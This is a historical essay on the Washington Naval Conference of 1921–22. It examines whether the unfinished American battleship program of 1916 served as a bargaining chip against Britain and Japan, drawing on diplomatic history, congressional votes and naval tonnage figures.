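# Building Programs as Bargaining Chips at the Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

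## The naval rivalry of 1919–1921 and the idea of a bargaining chip

The Washington Naval Conference met from November 12, 1921 to February 6, 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan, which had the three strongest navies, agreed to stop building battleships and to scrap many they already had, some of them half finished. France and Italy also joined, accepting lower limits on their fleets. All five had fought on the same side in the First World War, yet by 1921 the three leading navies were planning fleets with one another in mind. Historians still disagree about why the three governments gave up those plans. Political scientists returned to the case during the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators were bargaining over missiles.

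### Capital ships and how navies counted them

The rivalry was over capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the period. A battle cruiser gave up some armor for speed. Most admirals believed that the side with the stronger force of capital ships would win a naval war. Vice-Admiral Sir Osmond de Beauvoir Brock, deputy chief of the British naval staff, testified in January 1921: "give the Americans capital ships and give us none, America will defeat Great Britain" (quoted in Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994).

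The war had given some reason to doubt the value of battleships. According to a 2010 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, German submarines had devastated British merchant shipping while the battle fleets met in only one large, indecisive clash, and the American airman Billy Mitchell was insisting that bombs could sink battleships. Governments still measured naval strength by counting battleships.

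The negotiators at Washington measured warships in tons of displacement, which is the ship's weight, because a floating hull pushes aside its own weight of water. That weight varies with the load, so they had to decide what to include. The official text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), defines "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The ton is the long ton of 2,240 pounds. For ships built later, the treaty counts any warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in caliber.

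A tonnage figure leaves out age and design, and design mattered a great deal in 1921. Three British battle cruisers had blown up fighting the German fleet at Jutland, in the North Sea, in 1916, and designers concluded that ships needed thicker armor, especially on their decks, against shells falling steeply from long range. Guns were also growing, to 16 inches, and both changes added weight. The British battle cruiser *Hood*, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons, against 25,750 for the battleship *Royal Sovereign*, completed four years earlier. A post-Jutland ship, designed with the lessons of the battle, might cripple an older opponent at ranges where the older ship could do it much less harm.

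A navy could therefore own many capital ships and still face being outclassed. The treaty's tables divide each fleet into pre-Jutland and post-Jutland ships. At the start, Britain has 21 older ships and one newer one, the United States has 17 and one, and Japan has eight and two. The labels are a little loose, since the design of *Mutsu*, one of Japan's two newer ships, incorporated only some of the lessons of Jutland. Still, Britain's lead lay almost entirely in older ships that the next generation, then under construction, would outmatch.

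Capital ships took years to build. A legislature authorized a ship and then had to vote the money, usually year by year. The yard laid the keel, launched the hull once it could float, and then fitted much of the armor and the guns. A "program" in 1921 could therefore include ships almost ready for sea, bare keels, and ships that existed only on a list, such as several planned Japanese ships that had numbers but no names.

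### Three navies and an alliance

Britain came out of the war with the largest navy and no serious rival in European waters, since Germany's fleet was gone and the war had badly weakened the French and Russian navies. The British government stopped building capital ships and canceled three sister ships of *Hood*, partly in the hope that the Americans would show similar restraint.

The United States continued building the ten battleships and six battle cruisers that Congress had authorized in August 1916 to give the country a navy as strong as any other. Japan's naval leaders had regarded the United States as a likely enemy since 1907, and Japan had adopted a plan for a first-line fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. American war planners expected to send a fleet across the Pacific in any war with Japan, so they needed it to be considerably stronger than Japan's.

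These two programs were aimed mainly at each other, but they still worried London because either fleet might one day face the British. In December 1920, Prime Minister David Lloyd George told the Committee of Imperial Defence, the cabinet's advisory body on strategy, that entering a building race with the United States would be the biggest decision since 1914, and conceivably bigger than that one. For its delegation to Washington, the British Admiralty later projected that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships, Japan would have finished its sixteen, and Britain would have 13. These figures show what British planners feared, but the Admiralty wanted new ships and so had good reason to overstate foreign growth. It also assumed that three legislatures would keep paying for construction.

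The Anglo-Japanese Alliance, in force since 1902, further complicated the rivalry. Britain relied on it to protect its possessions in the Pacific. The current agreement dated from July 1911 and was due for renewal just as relations between Japan and the United States were getting worse. Americans disliked the prospect of a coalition between the two navies nearest in strength to their own. Britain would risk American hostility by renewing the alliance, but letting it lapse would mean losing its cheapest form of security in East Asia. When the prime ministers of the Empire met in London in June and July 1921, at their first such conference since the war, they disagreed about the problem.

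### The conference and the treaty

President Warren Harding, who had taken office that March, invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan to discuss the limitation of armament. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, explained the choice in his opening address, saying that these powers and the United States "control in the main the armament of the world" (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came for the talks on the Pacific and East Asia. Harding did not invite Soviet Russia or Germany, which the peace treaty had already disarmed at sea. Hughes led the American delegation, and Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, led the British. Japan's senior delegate was its navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo.

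The naval treaty of February 6, 1922, set the eventual capital-ship strengths of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 10:10:6, often written as 5:5:3. It capped replacement tonnage, the total each fleet could have once new ships had replaced old ones, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed to a naval holiday, under which they would lay down no capital ships for ten years from November 12, 1921, except two for Britain, some French and Italian replacements from 1927, and substitutes for any ship lost by accident. Britain, Japan and the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on specified Pacific islands. The treaty was to run at least until the end of 1936.

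| | Capital ships kept at the start | Of these, post-Jutland | Tonnage kept at the start | Final ceiling in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 1 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 1 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 2 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The tonnage ceilings make sense as multiples of the largest permitted ship. Fifteen ships of 35,000 tons come to 525,000 tons, and nine come to 315,000. The replacement tables reach 15, 15 and 9 ships in 1942. Until then the ratio was a target, and Britain kept more tonnage than the United States, nearly all of it in older ships.

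Many accounts give lower ceilings of 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Those figures come from Hughes's opening proposal, which the Associated Press (1921) and The Spectator (1921) reported that November. The negotiators raised them by 5 percent before signing, but Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) still lists the opening figures as the final limits. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* misstates the ratio as 15:15:10, which would have allowed Japan two-thirds of American strength instead of three-fifths. Japanese admirals cared intensely about differences of that size.

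The Anglo-Japanese alliance ended in the same round of diplomacy. Under a separate treaty of December 1921, Britain, Japan, France and the United States agreed to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to confer over disputes. The 1911 alliance agreement lapsed when that treaty took effect in August 1923. Britain therefore gave up the alliance as well as the ships it scrapped. A nine-power treaty dealt with China.

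### Two readings, and what makes a program a bargaining chip

On the leverage reading, Britain and Japan accepted limits because the United States could outbuild them. With American ships already under construction, both governments preferred an agreed ratio to the position their navies would have held after a race. On the exhaustion reading, all three governments were unwilling to pay for their programs, and the treaty recorded that unwillingness. On this view, the American ships were another expense that Washington wanted to escape, and the threat to finish them explains little about the result.

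The leverage reading treats those ships as a bargaining chip, meaning a weapons program that a government starts, continues or threatens in order to trade it for a rival's concession. More recently, Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, argues for gaining leverage this way in nuclear arms control with Russia and China.

A government with a building program under way can finish it, stop it for nothing, or stop it in exchange for something. The program works as a bargaining chip only if the government would rather trade than finish and would rather finish than stop for nothing, and the rival believes this. If the government prefers finishing to any trade on offer, it wants the program for its own sake, and the rival cannot get it to stop on those terms. If it would rather stop than pay to finish, the rival can wait for it to stop without offering anything.

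Officials of the same government often disagree about which of these situations they are in. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) describes two camps in the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the defense against nuclear missiles that the United States was developing in the 1980s. One camp hoped to trade it for deep cuts in Soviet missiles, and the other thought it far too important to trade. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* finds similar confusion in accounts of an earlier American missile defense, and argues that a weapon cannot be both proof of firm commitment and an expendable chip. That seems slightly too strict, since a government can be fully committed to finishing a weapon if talks fail and still be willing to give it up if they succeed. But this position is narrow and hard to hold in public, because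 every speech about how badly the country needs the weapon makes the eventual trade look like a surrender.

France came to Washington without a large group of capital ships under construction. Its delegation asked for a battle fleet equal to Japan's, but building one would have cost far more than a country still rebuilding from the war could spare. The French gave way and accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships, though they kept cruisers and submarines free of any limit on total tonnage. The episode fits the leverage reading, since the power without a building program got little of what it asked for in capital ships. It fits the exhaustion reading about as well, since France had no such program because it could not afford one.

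Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the weapons program, a difficulty the Arms Control Association also raises, so the evidence has to be indirect. For each program, it consists of the answers to four questions.

Speeches are poor evidence of whether a government would have finished its building program, because it would make the same speeches if it were bluffing. Better evidence comes from money voted, contracts placed and work done in the yards, and from private papers in which officials discuss what they will do if the talks collapse.

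If a rival can easily match a building program, threatening to build gains nothing and both sides end up poorer. If the rival cannot match it, almost any limit that leaves the rival better placed than it would be at the end of the race is worth accepting. A country may be unable to match a program because it lacks the shipyards and credit, or it may have both but be held back by ministers and voters who refuse to spend the money. The two readings of 1922 disagree largely over which kind of inability mattered. A rival can also answer a battleship with something cheaper, such as submarines or an ally.

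A trade also requires that both sides can measure what each gives up. Capital ships were unusually easy to measure because they were few, enormous, and individually named. Hughes told the conference that, on the advice of American naval experts, capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of the relative strength of whole navies. The treaty lists each ship to be kept or scrapped. Owners had to sink a ship marked for scrapping, break it up, or convert it into a target, and the rules specify what they had to remove within six months, including guns, ammunition, and fire-control instruments. The treaty provides for no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for ships of 30,000 tons.

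Hughes conceded that governments could not abandon ships under construction "without heavy loss." The money already spent was gone, and Britain's First Sea Lord, Admiral Sir David Beatty, worried that idle yards would lose the capacity to build large warships. As a program nears completion, it becomes a greater threat to rivals but harder for its owner to give up. Maurer, in the closing chapter of the Goldstein and Maurer volume, judges that the conference met while giving up the ships was still politically tolerable, and that one more year of construction might have changed this. The judgment rests on an extrapolation in which Maurer adds 20 or 25 percent to the American ships' state of completion in the official tables to account for another year's work. Whether the yards would have done that work depended on Congress, which controlled the money.

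## The American battleship program of 1916 and the failed attempt to trade it in 1919

Congress voted for the American ships in the summer of 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War. The House of Representatives approved the final version 282 to 51, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it on August 29. The three-year program included sixteen capital ships and many smaller warships. *The Naval Battle of Paris* (Jones, 2009) puts the naval appropriation at $300 million, more than double the previous year's.

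Britain's blockade and Germany's submarines were both interfering with American trade, and Washington could not know which side would win the war. Maurer argues in *Arms Control and the Washington Conference* that the 1916 program suited either outcome. If Germany won, it might seek colonies in the Western Hemisphere, and a strong American fleet could keep it out. If Britain won, the fleet would help Wilson shape the peace, above all by pressing Britain to accept the League of Nations.

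In September 1916, after the act had passed, Wilson spoke bluntly about pressing Britain. "Let us build a bigger navy than hers and do what we please!" he told his closest adviser, Colonel Edward House. The remark is better evidence of how Wilson hoped to use the ships than of why Congress voted for them. Many members of the House of Representatives had opposed such expensive ships until news of Jutland helped to change their minds.

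A fleet for defending the hemisphere, or for crossing the Pacific to fight Japan, was useful only if the yards finished it. But ships meant to pressure Britain might serve their purpose half built, and Wilson could cancel them once Britain yielded. Over the next three years, American officials never settled whether they were building the fleet for military use or as leverage over Britain.

### The sixteen ships

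All sixteen capital ships were to carry 16-inch guns, when no British capital ship had a gun larger than 15 inches. The first four were only moderately bigger than existing battleships. Navypedia's *South Dakota battleships* lists the next six at 43,200 tons, about a third heavier than the first four. Navypedia lists the battle cruisers at 43,500 tons.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | 16-inch guns each | Keels laid | State in February 1922 |
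|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (battleships) | Maryland, Colorado, Washington, West Virginia | 32,600 | 8 | April 1917 (Maryland); 1919–20 (the others) | Maryland in service; Washington 75.9% complete |
| South Dakota (battleships) | South Dakota, Indiana, Montana, North Carolina, Iowa, Massachusetts | 43,200 | 12 | January 1920 to April 1921 | From 11% to 38.5% complete |
| Lexington (battle cruisers) | Lexington, Constellation, Saratoga, Ranger, Constitution, United States | 43,500 | 8 | August 1920 to June 1921 | Two probably past 25%; four further behind |

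Together the sixteen ships would have displaced about 650,000 tons. The treaty later allowed the entire American battle fleet 525,000 tons, using a slightly different measure of displacement.

Construction under the program started late. Builders laid *Maryland*'s keel less than three weeks after the United States entered the war in April 1917, and no yard laid another battleship keel in the program until 1919. In 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships fast enough to threaten Britain with defeat, and the British wanted American yards to build destroyers instead of battleships.

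House saw a chance to get something in return, and in May 1917, without consulting Wilson, he raised the matter with Arthur Balfour, then Britain's foreign secretary. According to Gamble's *Decline of the Dreadnought* (1993), the two men arranged that the United States would forgo capital ships during the war and receive an option to buy British ones afterward. In *Foreign Secretary Arthur J. Balfour to Under Secretary Lord A. Robert Cecil*, Balfour also saw an advantage in a defensive alliance with the United States, if Britain could avoid offending Japan. In a cable that June, published by the US Naval History and Heritage Command, the British regretted that the sensitive situation in East Asia ruled out a guarantee or alliance for the moment. In July, Balfour was still writing to House about a possible naval agreement and stressing how badly the Admiralty needed destroyers (*Arthur James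 Balfour to Colonel House*, 1917).

Wilson annulled the arrangement, but the Americans postponed the battleships anyway. They could not credibly threaten to keep building them, because their own side might lose the war for lack of escorts. Admiral William Benson, the chief of naval operations, opposed the delay. He expected the United States to have more potential enemies than friends in the future and wanted it to rely on its own resources.

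Most of the building therefore took place after the war that had prompted it. The treaty's schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, lists thirteen unfinished American ships for scrapping: *Washington*, the six South Dakotas and the six battle cruisers. Two of the battle cruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, became aircraft carriers instead. Hughes told the conference that the United States had already spent more than $330 million on the fifteen ships then under construction.

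The six South Dakotas were between 11 and 38 percent complete when construction stopped, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)*. Maurer estimates that after another year's work, five of them and two of the battle cruisers would have been more than half complete. The three unfinished ships of the Colorado class might have been ready within 18 months. The treaty let the Americans finish two of the three, and *Colorado* entered service in August 1923, 18 months after the signing.

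For the larger ships, Maurer's allowance of 20 or 25 percent for a year's work may be slightly generous. Naval History and Heritage Command's *South Dakota (Battleship No. 49)* lists the ship as 38.5 percent complete almost two years after the New York Navy Yard laid its keel. At that average pace, about 20 percent a year, the ship would have needed three more years. Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, records a forecast that five of the battle cruisers would be ready around the end of 1924 and *Ranger* perhaps later, along with a warning that no accurate forecast was possible. So when the delegates met in November 1921, the American ships that most worried the British were roughly three years from completion.

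The Admiralty projected that in 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships and Britain 13 post-Jutland ones. The 1916 program could supply only sixteen of the American ships, so the other eight must have been somewhat older battleships or ships that Congress had yet to authorize. The British total was just as speculative, since *Hood* was the only post-Jutland ship Britain had. The remaining twelve match the upper end of the eight to twelve new ships that, by Maurer's account, the British government was resigned to building.

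Counting only ships already begun makes the comparison for the mid-1920s starker, with sixteen new American ships against *Hood* and many older British ones. Maurer considers twelve of the sixteen roughly comparable to *Hood* and judges that they would have distinctly outclassed the British battle fleet. Comparing the six battle cruisers to *Hood* overrates them, because their armor was much thinner. Even if they are excluded, Britain had nothing under construction in 1920 to match the South Dakotas.

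### The naval quarrel at Paris

In October 1918, with Germany close to defeat, Wilson asked Congress for a second program of ten more battleships and six more battle cruisers. A clause in the bill allowed him to cancel the ships if diplomacy produced an agreement, as Gamble notes, so anyone who read it could see that he might trade them away. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels told a congressional committee that authorizing the ships would help Wilson at the peace conference.

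The admirals wanted to keep the ships. Benson meant to build them and have a fleet equal to Britain's, while Wilson and House regarded the program mainly as a bargaining chip. In public, Daniels talked more like Benson. A letter in The Spectator in March 1919 quoted his hope of having "incomparably the strongest navy in the world." The correspondent concluded that the Americans intended to build it whether or not the peace conference created a League.

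Wilson had already tried using the ships as a threat during the armistice talks in the autumn of 1918. One of his peace terms, "freedom of the seas," would have protected neutral shipping in wartime and so deprived Britain of the blockade, which British leaders thought had done much to defeat Germany. House told the Allies that they could accept the term or see the United States build the strongest navy its resources permitted. Lloyd George replied that Britain would "spend her last guinea" to stay ahead, and the negotiators postponed the question. Wilson eventually dropped the demand, arguing that under a League of Nations there would be no neutrals to protect.

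British officials were unsure how seriously to take the threat. Jones describes an Admiralty memorandum of February 1919 that dismissed any American program for outright supremacy as a bluff and pointed to Republican hostility in Congress. Its author nevertheless advised ministers to be tactful, because a clumsy reaction might provoke the Americans into building ships that Wilson did not really want. Walter Long, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told Lloyd George that the Americans might be bluffing but that Britain could not assume they were.

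Lloyd George also had leverage over Wilson. To get the League through the US Senate, Wilson needed its covenant to recognize the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping outside powers from interfering in the Western Hemisphere. On March 26, 1919, Lloyd George ordered Lord Robert Cecil, who handled League questions for Britain, to veto the amendment that would add this recognition, hoping to make the Americans give up their plans to build warships in competition with Britain.

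When the First Sea Lord, Sir Rosslyn Wemyss, called on Daniels and asked about the building program, Benson lost his temper, and Daniels feared the two admirals would come to blows. Benson then asked Long whether Britain intended to remain supreme at sea at all hazards. "Well, Admiral, that is about the size of it," Long answered. Benson said such a policy would mean war between the two countries.

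Lloyd George tried next, over breakfast with Daniels on April 1. He argued that the Americans should stop work on their ships if they really believed in the League. Daniels would not consider limits until the League existed, and added that the United States needed a larger navy than Britain's because it had to protect the Western Hemisphere and its Pacific possessions. Each government wanted the other to move first, and they disagreed about a fair balance between the fleets.

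On April 6 Wilson sent for the ship that had brought him to Europe. Jones suspects that he was threatening to walk out as a bargaining tactic. The threat may have helped, though Wilson was also arguing with the French over the Rhineland at the time and had more than one reason to make it.

Cecil and House settled the dispute over the next few days. Cecil asked the Americans to give up the 1918 program and to consult Britain every year about naval plans. House, with Wilson's approval, agreed to abandon or modify the 1918 program and gave assurances that the United States did not intend to compete with Britain. He would not alter the 1916 program, but he agreed to hold back any of its ships that the yards had not yet begun. In return, Lloyd George stopped obstructing the League covenant and its Monroe Doctrine clause. He had obtained neither a formal limit on the American fleet nor an acknowledgment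 that Britain should have the larger one.

The promise to hold back ships looks substantial, because *Maryland* was the only one of the sixteen whose keel had been laid by April 1919. According to Jones, the postponement was to last until the two countries reached a naval agreement, which would have given Britain something close to a veto. Gamble says it was to last only until the peace treaty was signed. Gamble's version fits later events better, because Germany signed the treaty on June 28 and a New Jersey yard laid the keel of *Washington* two days later.

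The lasting American concession was therefore the 1918 program, which Wilson stopped supporting in May while keeping the ships that Congress had already authorized. Congress had never authorized the 1918 program, and in Jones's view the Senate was not going to approve it, so Wilson could probably never have built the ships he gave up.

Jones reports that most historians have called the outcome a draw, but is harsher about Wilson's tactics. Jones argues that Britain already supported most of Wilson's aims, so the threat gained him little and damaged relations with the ally he most needed. Jones also cites the historian Seth Tillman, who found no evidence that the prospect of American competition changed Britain's basic position.

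The criticism is persuasive about the League, which Cecil had championed from early on, but less so about the naval quarrel, because the British were worried about the ships themselves. Congress had already authorized sixteen capital ships, and the Admiralty would have wanted to stop them even if Wilson had never mentioned them at Paris.

Britain could also bargain with the surrendered German fleet at Scapa Flow in the Orkney Islands. Lloyd George had agreed to sink Britain's share of it on the understanding that the Americans would stop building against Britain, but the American delegates did not think they had agreed to this. Long then warned that Britain might have to keep its share and use it, which would have quickly added modern battleships without paying for new ones. The German crews ended the dispute on June 21 by sinking their own ships.

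### Lord Grey's mission and the Hood class

That summer Lloyd George tried to reopen the question by sending Lord Grey, who had been foreign secretary when the war began, to Washington as ambassador. House was in London and dined with Grey and Lord Haldane, another former minister, to discuss the request. House reported afterward, in *Colonel E. M. House to President Wilson*, that the government hoped to settle three matters with the United States: the naval program, Ireland and the League.

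Grey expected no difficulty over the navy because he thought Britain should not build against the United States, however many ships the Americans laid down. He told House that the government had disregarded the American program while he was in office. Ministers had considered war between the two countries inconceivable and had accepted that the United States could win a building race. Grey admitted that this was the liberal view and that naval circles did not share it.

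The conversation is useful evidence for the view that the building program gave the Americans leverage, since Grey, a senior British statesman, privately took for granted that they could outbuild Britain. But he concluded that Britain should stay out of the race, not that it should make concessions to get a treaty. A government that followed his advice would have had little reason to offer the Americans anything to stop building.

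Grey went to Washington, but his mission failed. Wilson suffered a stroke in early October and never received him, and in November the Senate rejected the peace treaty, which included the League Covenant. That month Grey advised Lloyd George to keep naval spending moderate because he expected the Americans to follow Britain's example.

Britain had already set that example by canceling *Hood*'s three sister ships, though cost was also a reason. According to Gamble, the Admiralty decided to drop its newest battle cruisers soon after learning that its unlimited wartime credit would end in March 1919 and that new construction would then need Treasury approval.

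The halt made little impression on House. He told Wilson that the British were still finishing many other warships "because of us, and for no other reason," though their government said the ships were too far advanced to waste. American yards laid the keels of all six South Dakotas and all six battle cruisers within nineteen months of Grey's advice. Britain had canceled its ships without asking for anything in return, so the Americans lost nothing by continuing to build.

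### What had changed by 1921

The United States had the same 1916 program in 1919 as in 1921, and it was already much richer than Britain. If the ability to outbuild Britain were enough to produce a treaty, it should have produced one at Paris. The argument that exhaustion led to the treaty has a similar problem, because Britain was cutting its navy to save money in 1919 and the two governments still failed to agree.

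Britain and the United States disagreed at Paris mostly about rank. The British insisted on having the larger fleet and the Americans on having an equal one, so no tonnage figure could satisfy both. But in March 1920, the First Lord of the Admiralty announced that Britain would maintain a navy at least equal to any other. A treaty giving the two countries equal battle fleets could meet that standard. Maurer treats Britain's acceptance of parity as a precondition of the 1922 settlement, and it is probably the most important difference between the Paris and Washington negotiations.

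The American ships contributed to that change. Gamble argues that Britain was trying to combine naval supremacy with economy, and that continued American construction made this impossible. If so, the program affected British policy more in 1920 and 1921, as construction continued, than it had when Wilson was using it as a threat. Gamble also gives weight to the cabinet's declining faith in the battleship as a weapon, a factor that neither reading of the treaty includes.

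By 1921 the Americans also had more to give up. At Paris they had laid one keel and had a bill before Congress, and the Admiralty could reasonably suspect a bluff. Two years later they had fifteen ships under construction. Grey had advised Britain to ignore the American program, but during the winter of 1920–21 Lloyd George's government reluctantly concluded that it would have to build new capital ships if it could not get an agreement.

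Hughes's terms were also simpler than Wilson's. Wilson had wanted British support for the League in return for naval restraint, and nobody could say how many battleships that support was worth. Hughes would offer to scrap American ships if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs. Japan's presence mattered because an agreement with Britain alone would have left the Americans with a reason to keep building for the Pacific. House had told Wilson in 1919 that the only coalition that might endanger the United States was one between Britain and Japan.

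Wilson had faced a hostile Republican Congress, but his successor, Harding, was a Republican with majorities in both houses. In December 1920, as president-elect, Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine." He appeared determined to finish the 1916 program, although opposition to paying for it was by then growing in Congress.

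## Whether Congress would have paid to finish the American ships

After the war, Congress became less willing to approve annual funding for the sixteen ships it had authorized in 1916. The General Board, the senior admirals who advised the navy secretary on fleet size and policy, complained in 1919 and 1920 that the program was falling behind.

From early 1920 until the summer of 1921 the American economy was in recession, and taxes were still high because of the war. In the Goldstein and Maurer volume, the historian Thomas Buckley writes that the public wanted relief from those taxes and from the cost of a large military. Pacifist groups were growing and campaigning hard, but Buckley thinks most people cared more about taxes than about preventing war. If so, the Americans were in a weaker bargaining position than the popularity of disarmament might suggest, because stopping work on the ships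 would save taxpayers the same money whether or not Britain and Japan stopped too.

### Borah's resolution and the naval bill

In December 1920 William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan cut their naval building by half for five years. Borah had fought to keep the country out of the League of Nations. President Wilson had warned that the United States would have to arm itself heavily if it stayed out, and Borah wanted to show the opposite, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

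*Practical Disarmament*, a 1920 Harvard Crimson editorial, pointed out that the resolution also answered a Japanese objection that disarmament was unwise while the Americans remained free to build. It described Navy Secretary Daniels pleading with a House committee for $600 million and calling a five-year halt a "blunder worse than a crime." In January Borah then proposed stopping work for six months while experts studied whether aircraft and submarines had overtaken the battleship. The General Board answered that the battleship would remain the backbone of the fleet.

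None of this stopped the funding. In mid-February 1921 the House passed a naval bill that funded the 1916 program, though the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) reported that it also cut enlisted strength from 170,000 to 120,000. One amendment, described by the Bay of Plenty Times (1921), would have withheld money for the program until the new president called a disarmament conference. The act Congress eventually passed contains no such condition.

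That Congress expired in March without finishing the bill, and the new one started over. At the end of April the House defeated every disarmament proposal and approved $396 million by 217 votes to 15, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921). The Senate wanted to spend nearly $500 million. The chambers also disagreed about the number of sailors. On May 24 senators voted 45 to 23 to keep 120,000 men, according to JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021), which draws on the New York Tribune. The Senate bill provided for 20,000 more men than the House's, and Senator Irvine Lenroot put the extra cost at $25 million to $30 million.

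In the same week the Senate unanimously added Borah's request for a conference to the bill, although it rejected two other disarmament amendments. Harding opposed Borah's amendment. Frank Mondell, the House Republican leader, had indicated in April that the president wanted no move toward disarmament until other countries were sure to understand American motives. Mondell confirmed Harding's opposition after meeting him in late May, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah* (2021). A Utah newspaper reported under the headline *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment* that Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee then offered a substitute supporting Harding's own declared plan to call a conference.

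Harding gave way at the end of June. He wrote to Mondell that he cared more about a favorable attitude in Congress than about the wording, and the House adopted Borah's text by 330 votes to 4. Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* records that the Senate accepted the final bill on July 6 by 43 votes to 7.

The act, which became law on July 12, appropriated $90 million for the "increase of the Navy": $53 million for hulls and machinery, $33 million for armor and guns, and $4 million for submarines. The Navy could spend the money only on vessels already under construction, which included all fifteen unfinished capital ships. In the last section of the same act, Congress asked the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing naval building. Borah had proposed a 50 percent cut, but the act called for a substantial reduction each year for five years, on whatever terms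 the three governments could agree on.

The Navy's total for the year was about $410 million, according to the Evening Post's *United States Navy* (1921). That was about two-thirds of what Daniels had wanted and much closer to the House's figure than to the Senate's. It was slightly below the $425 million that a House committee had approved for the previous year, according to an earlier cable also headed *United States Navy*. In September, two months before the conference, the Navy Department asked for the same amount again.

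### What it would have cost to finish

Figures public at the time allow a rough estimate of the remaining cost. Twelve of the fifteen unfinished ships were well under half complete, so if spending roughly kept pace with the work, finishing all fifteen would have cost more than the $330 million already spent. At $90 million a year, that would have taken nearly four years, even if the Navy had spent nothing on smaller warships. Money left over from earlier appropriations might have shortened that time. But to have most of the battle cruisers ready around the end of 1924, Congress would have had to keep appropriating at least $90 million a year, and probably more.

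The fleet would also have needed crews, maintenance, and more cruisers and destroyers to accompany the big ships. In 1921 the House was voting money for battleships while cutting the number of sailors to man them.

Buckley reports serious doubts inside the Harding administration that Congress would pay to complete the capital ships, let alone the vessels needed to support them. He sets out five courses open to the administration. The most ambitious was to finish the program, match any further foreign building and fortify American islands in the Pacific. Buckley thinks the administration was right to conclude that neither Congress nor the public would support this.

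Even if Congress had paid to finish the ships, the United States might not have gained an advantage. Buckley gives an estimate of 10:11:9 for the capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in 1928 if all three had finished their programs. The United States would therefore have been weaker relative to Japan than it was under the treaty, unless Japan had run out of money first.

Another possibility was to finish only the 1916 ships and negotiate around 1926 from a stronger position. Buckley thinks few Americans would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. Stopping construction without a treaty would have pleased taxpayers but left Britain and Japan free to build. Joining the Anglo-Japanese Alliance would have met the same resistance in Congress as the League had. The remaining option, which Harding took, was to trade ships that Congress might never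 have paid to finish for limits on the other two navies.

Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), also argues that Congress and the public would not have supported a vigorous buildup. Both writers can point to the years after the treaty, when Congress did not build the navy even up to the permitted limits. But the treaty was by then limiting foreign battleship fleets, so those years are weaker evidence of what Congress would have done if Britain and Japan had refused any limit.

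A cable of March 1922, *Effect of Washington Treaty*, reports that a House subcommittee expected to save at least $175 million on the Navy in the following year, with only $9 million "directly traceable" to the conference. The $9 million looks too small and may be a misprint, since Congress had voted $90 million for construction the year before and the treaty stopped work on most of the capital ships. If the figure is correct, it would mean that Congress was going to make nearly all the cuts anyway.

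### Harding's plan for a refusal

There is good private evidence that, if the conference failed, Harding meant to use its failure to get the ships built. About a month before the opening, he said he would talk patiently to the other powers at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Maurer says Harding was speaking to a friendly journalist, while the U.S. Naval Institute article reports that he said much the same to Hughes.

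On October 12, 1921, Henry Cabot Lodge, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and one of the American delegates, dined with Harding at the White House. Lodge wrote in his diary that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built." Harding also wanted to open the conference with an offer that would satisfy the country and force the other powers to answer. Lodge felt sure that Britain and Japan would refuse it, and he expected them to be blamed for the failure.

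Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, wrote in his diary on October 20 that Harding had told Hughes and Edwin Denby, the new navy secretary, that the opening proposal had to "prove the honesty of our intentions to the country," so that Congress would support the administration's plans if any European power refused. The Naval Institute article adds that Harding asked for a plan "sufficiently drastic" to do this.

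The reasoning depended on Borah's argument that Britain and Japan would probably stop building if asked. Until someone asked them, a member of Congress could vote against the ships on those grounds. The American proposal would ask them in public, and it had to include a real American sacrifice, because a plan that protected the new American ships would have given them a respectable reason to refuse. If they turned down a generous offer, Borah would have lost his best argument, and the 330 representatives who had voted for a conference would have seen it fail. Harding could then go back to those representatives for the money to finish the ships.

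British and Japanese ministers might suspect that Congress was about to stop paying for the ships, but they also had to consider whether rejecting the American offer would persuade it to continue. The threat to build could therefore be doubtful before the conference and still be dangerous to a government thinking of refusing. Harding probably strengthened the threat by appointing as delegates both Lodge and Oscar Underwood, the leader of the Democratic minority in the Senate. If the talks had collapsed, senior figures from both parties could have told the Senate at first hand who was responsible.

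The plan had weaknesses. A refusal would have shown that Britain and Japan were unwilling to stop building, but it would not have lowered taxes or the cost of the ships. A foreign government could also have accepted the principle and bargained over the details, which would have made it harder for Harding to blame anyone. The diaries show only how he expected Congress to behave.

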